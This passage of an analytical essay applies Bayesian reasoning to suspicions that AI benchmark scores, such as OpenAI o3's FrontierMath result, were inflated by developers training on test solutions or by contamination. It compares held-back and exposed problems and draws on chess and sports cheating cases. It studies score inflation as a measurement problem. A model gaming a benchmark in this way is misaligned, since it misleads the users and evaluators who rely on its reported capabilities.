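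In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got 10%, which seemed to confirm the critics' suspicions. If OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, the 15-point difference is about four times its standard deviation, so luck is a poor explanation. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three other possible explanations. OpenAI may have put better software around the model, allowed it more computing time for each problem, or used an easier selection of problems.

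OpenAI had mentioned the computing time from the start. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes its research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that the 10% matches a lower figure OpenAI also published in December. Training on the solutions would not explain the gap well, since the released version would presumably have benefited too. The 10% score was still five times the previous record.

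Epoch has since reported separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and for the rest. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

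The first row concerns GPT-5.2 Pro, which raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31%. The model did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, though a critic might have suspected that OpenAI's access to the others was responsible for the record. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch held back.

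The test did not support the suspicion about these models, but it has limits. If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. The held-back problems may therefore be easier, which could hide a moderate benefit from leaked solutions in the other group. In Tiers 1–3 the difference goes the other way. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-back problems, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with both no inflation and 20 points of it. OpenAI also has the questions for those 53 problems, but not Epoch's solutions.

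OpenAI had similar access when it built the later models, and their results show no clear sign that it took advantage of that access. This makes it more believable that o3's score was honest. But it doesn't settle what happened in December 2024, because the later models are different and OpenAI never publicly released the version of o3 that scored 25.2%.

The benchmark's mistakes might provide a better test. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If any of those errors were in the answer key, a model that had learned the old key would sometimes have repeated them, while a model that worked the problems out itself would have had little reason to. OpenAI could check this if it still has o3's answers from December 2024.

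## Judging a score when the rate of misconduct is unknown

Investigators made progress on Qwen2.5 and Llama 4 because somebody found better evidence than the score. On the day of a release, the score is often the only evidence, and the verdict then depends mostly on the prior probability of misconduct. The table applies Bayes' rule to three likelihood ratios from the earlier examples. A score of exactly 75% could give a ratio of at most about 5.1, Maharaj and colleagues' figures for Nakamura's streak gave 35, and the twin test with a 14-point gap gave about 250.

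| Prior probability of guilt | Ratio of 5.1 | Ratio of 35 | Ratio of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.35% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% | 72% |
| 10% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| 50% | 84% | 97% | 99.6% |

In the middle column, the same evidence leaves the accused almost certainly innocent or almost certainly guilty, depending on the prior. A critic who ignores the prior is in effect using the bottom row, but the top row is just as arbitrary if nobody has measured the rate of misconduct. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, a 95% probability of guilt requires a likelihood ratio of about 190,000, which a benchmark score is unlikely to provide. Someone who picks that prior because it sounds cautious has practically decided to acquit before looking at the evidence.

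Chess officials face the same problem but have better data. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, considers a player whose moves earn a *z*-score of 3.54, which honest players reach about once in 5,000 times. He puts the prior probability of cheating at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 in person. If we simply use 5,000 as the likelihood ratio, the odds of cheating are between 25 and 100 to 1 online, but at most even in person. We don't know whether the rate of deliberate inflation of benchmark scores is closer to the online or the in-person rate of cheating.

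### A range of priors, or the sum in reverse

The simplest response is to report the result for several priors and let readers choose, which is honest but may not help much. With a likelihood ratio of 35, priors from 1% to 10% give probabilities of guilt from 26% to 80%, so critics and defenders can each quote the figure that suits them.

It is often more useful to start from the verdict and work backwards. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1950. Dividing the odds that a verdict requires by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds that it needs. A 95% probability of guilt is odds of 19 to 1, so with a ratio of 35 the prior odds must be

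19 / 35 ≈ 0.54

or a prior probability of about 35%. To bring the probability of guilt below 5% on the same evidence, the prior has to be under 0.15%. Anyone whose prior lies between 0.15% and 35% should accept neither verdict, and that probably includes most people who have thought about the question.

In the worked example, a critic who sees a score of exactly 75% can be 95% confident that it is fraudulent only if they put the probability of fraud at 79% or more before seeing the score.

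Held and colleagues report an objection that working backwards permits "cheating", because people can choose whatever prior gives them the answer they want. They reply that the calculation only identifies the prior, which must then be plausible given other knowledge. This reply is weaker for benchmarks, where there is so little other knowledge to check the prior against that nobody can show a prior of 35% is too high. Still, a critic who has to defend the claim that about a third of comparable scores are fraudulent makes a much clearer argument than one who only says that the score looks impossible.

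Good also used the method to find out what people's priors are. His example was extrasensory perception (ESP), on which sceptics and believers will never agree on a prior. Suppose someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess is ten times as likely with perfect ESP as by luck, so *n* correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10^*n*. Good would ask a sceptic how many correct guesses in a row would make ESP more likely than not. If the answer is 20, the sceptic's prior odds are about 1 to 10^20.

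The same question works for contamination. Suspicious scores might be checked with independent tests, each of which multiplies the odds of contamination by 20 if positive. A defender of the developer who would still think contamination unlikely after one positive result but likely after two has prior odds between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20. It's best to ask before anyone runs the tests, because people can adjust their answers once they know the results.

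### How much a p-value can prove

Sometimes a critic has no likelihood ratio, only a *p*-value, which here is the probability that an honest model would score at least this high. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived a limit on how much such a number can prove. For *p* below about 0.37, their formula implies that

highest likelihood ratio = 1 / (−*e* × *p* × ln *p*)

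where *e* is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For *p* = 0.01 this is 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605), or about 8. A critic who reads the same *p*-value as odds of 99 to 1 has exaggerated the evidence at least twelvefold. The last column of the table combines the limit with the reverse calculation, as Held and colleagues also do.

| *p*-value | Highest likelihood ratio | Lowest prior that allows a 95% verdict |
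|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 70% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 26% |

Sellke and colleagues explain the low ratios with a simulation of drug trials in which half the drugs do almost nothing. Among trials with a *p*-value close to 0.05, at least 23%, and typically close to half, involve a useless drug. A drug that works well usually produces a *p*-value far below 0.05, so a value near 0.05 is unusual for that drug too. Even in the case most favourable to the drug, an effective one gives a *p*-value between 0.04 and 0.05 only 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% for a useless one.

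That is a ratio of 3.7, which is higher than the 2.5 in the table. The formula's limit applies only to an accuser who doesn't know how large the effect should be and considers small effects at least as likely as large ones. Someone who predicted exactly the right size in advance can get a higher ratio. In the worked example, the chance of an honest score of 75% or more was 1 in 28, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.1, while a leak that adds exactly 15 points gives 5.1. For *p* = 0.01 and normally distributed errors, a leak of exactly the right size gives a ratio of about 15.

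Outsiders rarely know how much a leak would have added to a score, so 8 is a reasonable upper limit for most accusations with a *p*-value of 0.01. Sellke and colleagues recommend the formula when there is no explicit alternative, and acknowledge that it is biased against the innocent explanation. The formula also doesn't correct a *p*-value that is too low, so the limit will be too high if a critic searched 6,000 scores for the strangest one or assumed that forecasts are more accurate than they are.

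### Leaving the prior to others, or stating it

Forensic scientists can leave the prior to the court. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2025) quotes European guidelines under which an expert reports the likelihood ratio and does not judge guilt. An expert who has no alternative explanation to compare must state in the report that it does not assess the strength of the evidence.

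An auditor of AI models could do the same, for example by reporting that a gap between old and new questions is 250 times as likely with a leak of a certain size as without one. But no court then weighs that ratio alongside the other evidence. Many readers will treat a ratio of 35 as 35 to 1 odds of guilt, which puts them back in the bottom row of the first table.

Boonstra and Meester's two cases show how well the method works when the evidence is overwhelming. In the first, officials accused a pair of professional bridge players of signalling with the first card they played. Placing it vertically supposedly meant that the player held an ace, king or queen in that suit. The direction matched the alleged code on 83 of 85 occasions. If players using the code follow it 90% of the time, Boonstra and Meester report a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10^19, but their formula gives about ten times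 that.

The prior has two parts: the probability that the pair cheated, and the probability that they used this code out of all the useful ones. Suppose the first is 1 in 10,000 and there are a million possible codes. Even with the paper's lower figure, the odds of guilt are then about 4 billion to 1. When the ratio is this large, people can disagree about the prior and still reach the same conclusion.

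The second case concerns the Houston Astros baseball team, whose players banged on a rubbish bin in 2017 to tell the batter what kind of pitch was coming. For games against the New York Yankees with 267 recorded pitches and 85 bangs, Boonstra and Meester calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10^30. They assume that without cheating there would be a bang on at most 10% of pitches, because the average early in the season was 1.5%. If unrelated bangs could happen at any rate, the same method gives a ratio of about 10^8, so the 10% limit raises the ratio by a factor of more than 10^20. Reporting only the likelihood ratio therefore doesn't remove judgement from the analysis. With benchmark scores, where ratios are often below 10, changing an assumption like this can eliminate the evidence.

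Boonstra and Meester leave the choice of a prior to the decision-maker, but they argue for stating it openly. They say that a prior can be personal, but whoever chooses it has to justify it, and that it brings in relevant facts the analysis would otherwise ignore. They add that few people would consider the probability of cheating astronomically small in high-stakes professional sport.

Critics of benchmark scores could likewise divide the prior into parts. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer would deliberately inflate any score, a 25% chance that it would then choose this benchmark, and a 50% chance that it would do so by training on the test. The prior for the full accusation is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 2.5%, which a likelihood ratio of 35 raises to 47%. All three numbers are guesses, but a reader who disagrees can see which one to change. Dividing the prior also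 penalises accusations invented to fit the data, because an elaborate story has a low prior even when it explains the score perfectly.

Boonstra and Meester also say that the presumption of innocence requires a very small prior. I think the presumption should not determine the prior in public disputes about AI, where people want to know what probably happened as well as whom to punish. If we lower the prior to protect the innocent and then also demand a high probability before accusing anyone, we count the same concern twice. It is clearer to estimate the probability as accurately as possible and protect the innocent through the standard of proof.

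### Estimating the rate from many models

If we don't know the prior, perhaps we can estimate it by testing many models and counting the surprises. Let *f* be the share of models with surprising scores, *a* the share of honest models that get one, and *b* the share of inflated models that do. Then the share of inflated models is

(*f* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

In the imaginary group of 1,000 models, 45 scores looked surprising. They were 1 in 28 of the honest scores and half of the inflated ones. Putting 0.045, 0.036 and 0.5 into the formula gives the correct share of inflated scores, 2%.

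That calculation used the true values of *a* and *b*, but for real models we have to guess them. The next table uses the same 45 surprising scores and varies only the guesses.

| Honest models with surprising scores | Inflated models with surprising scores | Estimated share inflated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 3.6% | 50% | 2% |
| 4.5% | 50% | 0% |
| 3.6% | 10% | 14% |

Even if both guesses are right, chance could easily put the number of surprising scores a dozen above or below 45, which is more than the surplus of about 10.

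The method is circular because measuring *a* requires a group of honest models, and we don't know which models are honest. Forecasters usually estimate their typical error from all published scores. If many of those scores are inflated, the measured error will be larger, inflated scores will look less surprising, and the estimated rate of inflation will be too low. Chess.com could partly avoid this problem by simulating honest games from players' ratings. For AI, the best substitute would be to run twin tests on randomly chosen models, which would measure how common inflated scores are, whether or not the inflation is deliberate.

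### More than two explanations

So far the calculations have compared guilt with innocence, but a surprising score has several possible causes. Bayes' rule works for any number of them. It multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability that it would produce the evidence, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

In the table below, the priors are invented, and every kind of inflation makes the score five times as likely as honest ability does.

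| Explanation | Prior | Relative probability of the score | After the score | After a positive twin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ability | 80% | 1 | 44% | 1% |
| Accidental contamination | 15% | 5 | 42% | 93% |
| Deliberate training on the test | 1% | 5 | 3% | 6% |
| Exploit or grading error | 4% | 5 | 11% | 0.2% |

The last column shows the results if a twin test multiplies the odds of both kinds of contamination by 100 relative to the other two explanations. This figure is lower than the earlier 250 because the gap between scores on old and new questions partly repeats the evidence from the original score. An exploit or a lenient grader should help equally on old and new questions, so the gap is evidence against those explanations too.

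Contamination is now almost certain, and the probability of misconduct has risen from 1% to 6%. Without evidence of intent, that probability can't exceed 1 in 16, no matter how many tests confirm that the model saw the questions. Accidental contamination was 15 times as likely as deliberate training at the start, and both would produce the same score and the same gap.

The list of possible explanations also has to be complete. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why in a discussion of reports of ESP. Suppose somebody in Good's experiment guesses 20 digits correctly, and an observer had given ESP a prior probability of 1 in 10^15. The likelihood ratio of 10^20 should apparently make the observer believe in ESP at odds of 100,000 to 1. Jaynes pointed out that most scientists would not be convinced, and that this need not be irrational, because the result also makes explanations they had left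 out more probable, such as trickery or a recording error. If the prior for trickery was 1 in 1,000, and a trickster would also get all 20 right, trickery remains a trillion times as likely as ESP. Another 20 correct guesses would make luck even less plausible but would not change the odds between ESP and trickery.

Bayesian Spectacles alludes to this argument when discussing Nakamura. It would not treat a 12–0 online win over Magnus Carlsen as much evidence that Nakamura cheated, since Carlsen might have had connection problems or been drinking heavily. Nobody would think to include those possibilities in the model before seeing such a result.

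With AI scores, the neglected explanation may be a mislabelled version of the model, a faulty grader or a real breakthrough. Suppose that forecasts of ordinary progress have errors of only 4 points, so that a 15-point surprise is very unlikely without some special cause. A critic who compares only ordinary progress and cheating, and gives cheating a prior of 2%, will conclude that the model is 82% likely to have cheated. If we add a 2% chance of a new training method that would produce the same score, the probability of cheating drops to 45% on the same evidence. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was such a breakthrough, and a forecaster who had looked only at earlier progress would have given it almost no chance.

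Leaving an explanation out is the same as giving it a prior of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule that only logical truths and falsehoods should get a probability of 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Ben Finegold broke it with his 0% for Nakamura, and critics break it when they say that an honest model could not possibly have reached some score. Nobody can list every explanation, so it is sensible to reserve a few per cent for causes that no one has thought of, and this reserve matters more as scores become more extreme.

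### Different standards for different actions

Even a perfect estimate of the probability of guilt would not tell a critic what to do, because that also depends on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a score is inflated, *W* the cost of acting against an honest model and *M* the cost of failing to act against an inflated one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

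*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

As a first example, a rerun on private questions might cost $5,000 and always reveal an inflated score, while leaving such a score uncorrected would cost customers $100,000. The rerun wastes $5,000 if the score is honest and saves a net $95,000 if it is inflated. It is therefore worth running when the probability that the score is inflated exceeds 5,000 / 100,000, or 5%. If the rerun caught only half of inflated scores, this threshold would be 10%.

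A public accusation of cheating does far more damage if it is wrong. If a false accusation costs the developer and the critic $1.9 million between them, and staying silent about a true one costs $100,000, an accusation is justified only when the probability of cheating is above 1.9 / 2.0, or 95%. The threshold should probably be even higher before a rerun, because waiting for the result is an easy way to avoid a mistake.

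These thresholds make disagreements about the prior less important. Suppose a model scores exactly 75%, with a likelihood ratio of 5.1. Someone with a prior of 2% will put the probability of inflation at 9%, and someone with a prior of 50% will put it at 84%. Both should still order the rerun, and neither should make the accusation, because the rerun is worthwhile for any prior above about 1% and the accusation only for priors above 79%. An accusation of misconduct also needs evidence of intent, as the 1 in 16 limit showed.

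Chess has explicit standards of this kind. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, says officials may judge a player on statistics alone at a *z*-score of 5. If there is other evidence, such as a phone in the playing hall, a score of 2.5 is enough to give strong support. In his slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, he proposes a *z* of 3 for telling tournament directors to watch a player more closely. He notes that, with about 1,000 recorded performances a week, some honest player should exceed 4 every seven or eight months, and exceed 5 less than once in 60 years.

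FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) adopt the same two figures for play over the board but set a lower threshold of 4.25 for online chess, where cheating is more common. If a player scores above the threshold and FIDE starts disciplinary proceedings, the player has to rebut a presumption of cheating. An honest player reaches 4.25 about once in 94,000 times. Allowing for the rate of cheating online, FIDE puts the odds against fair play at about 1,000 to 1, near the top of its target range of 99% to 99.9%.

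That figure is probably too high for a player who only just reaches the threshold, for the same reason that a *p*-value of 0.01 is not odds of 99 to 1. If cheating shifts the bell curve without changing its width, a score of exactly 4.25 is at most about 8,400 times as likely for a cheat as for an honest player. With a prior of 1%, the odds that the player cheated are then at most 84 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. For over-the-board play, a score of exactly 5 with Regan's priors gives a probability of at most 96 to 98%. These probabilities are high but fall short of FIDE's standard. Convicting a player well above the threshold is much less likely to be a mistake.

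Copying these thresholds for benchmarks would be a mistake. Regan has checked that his *z*-scores follow the normal curve for large numbers of presumably honest players, but nobody has done this for forecasts of AI scores. Under the heavier-tailed curve from the forecasting example, an honest model would score at least five standard deviations above its forecast about once in 180 times, versus once in 3.5 million under the normal curve.

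FIDE's rules on complaints transfer better to benchmark scores. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if its only basis is that someone is playing better than expected for their rating. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an official during a competition, but accusing someone without reasonable grounds is an offence. For a surprising benchmark score, the equivalent would be to send the developer questions and request a rerun before commenting publicly.

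### Incentives to cheat

The best reason to start with a high prior is that developers have much to gain. A record score can attract customers and investors within hours, outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and a developer caught with a contaminated model can say the contamination was accidental. Bayesian Spectacles considered Nakamura's prior tiny because he had little to gain and much to lose. If that argument is right, strong incentives and weak penalties should raise the prior for AI developers.

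This is a good argument against using a figure like 1 in 10,000 from chess. It also supports routine private testing of every important model, since the threshold for a rerun is so low, and a higher prior on selective reporting, which is easier to excuse than secretly training on the test.

Developers' incentive to inflate scores is not enough to estimate how often they do it, because nobody knows whether competition makes inflation twice or fifty times as common as it would otherwise be. Most developers have similar incentives, so incentives do little to identify which of them cheated. The rewards for a high score also encourage honest work on the skills the benchmark tests, which makes surprising honest scores more common.

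A developer who responds to incentives would also try not to get caught, perhaps by adding 5 points instead of 15. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for a score of exactly 75% is then 2.5, so concluding that cheating is 95% likely requires a prior of about 88%. With that prior, a model that scored the 60% forecasters expected would still be 86% likely to have cheated. A critic who relies on incentives to reach 95% therefore has nearly as strong a case against models with ordinary scores, because the surprising score adds little to the accusation.
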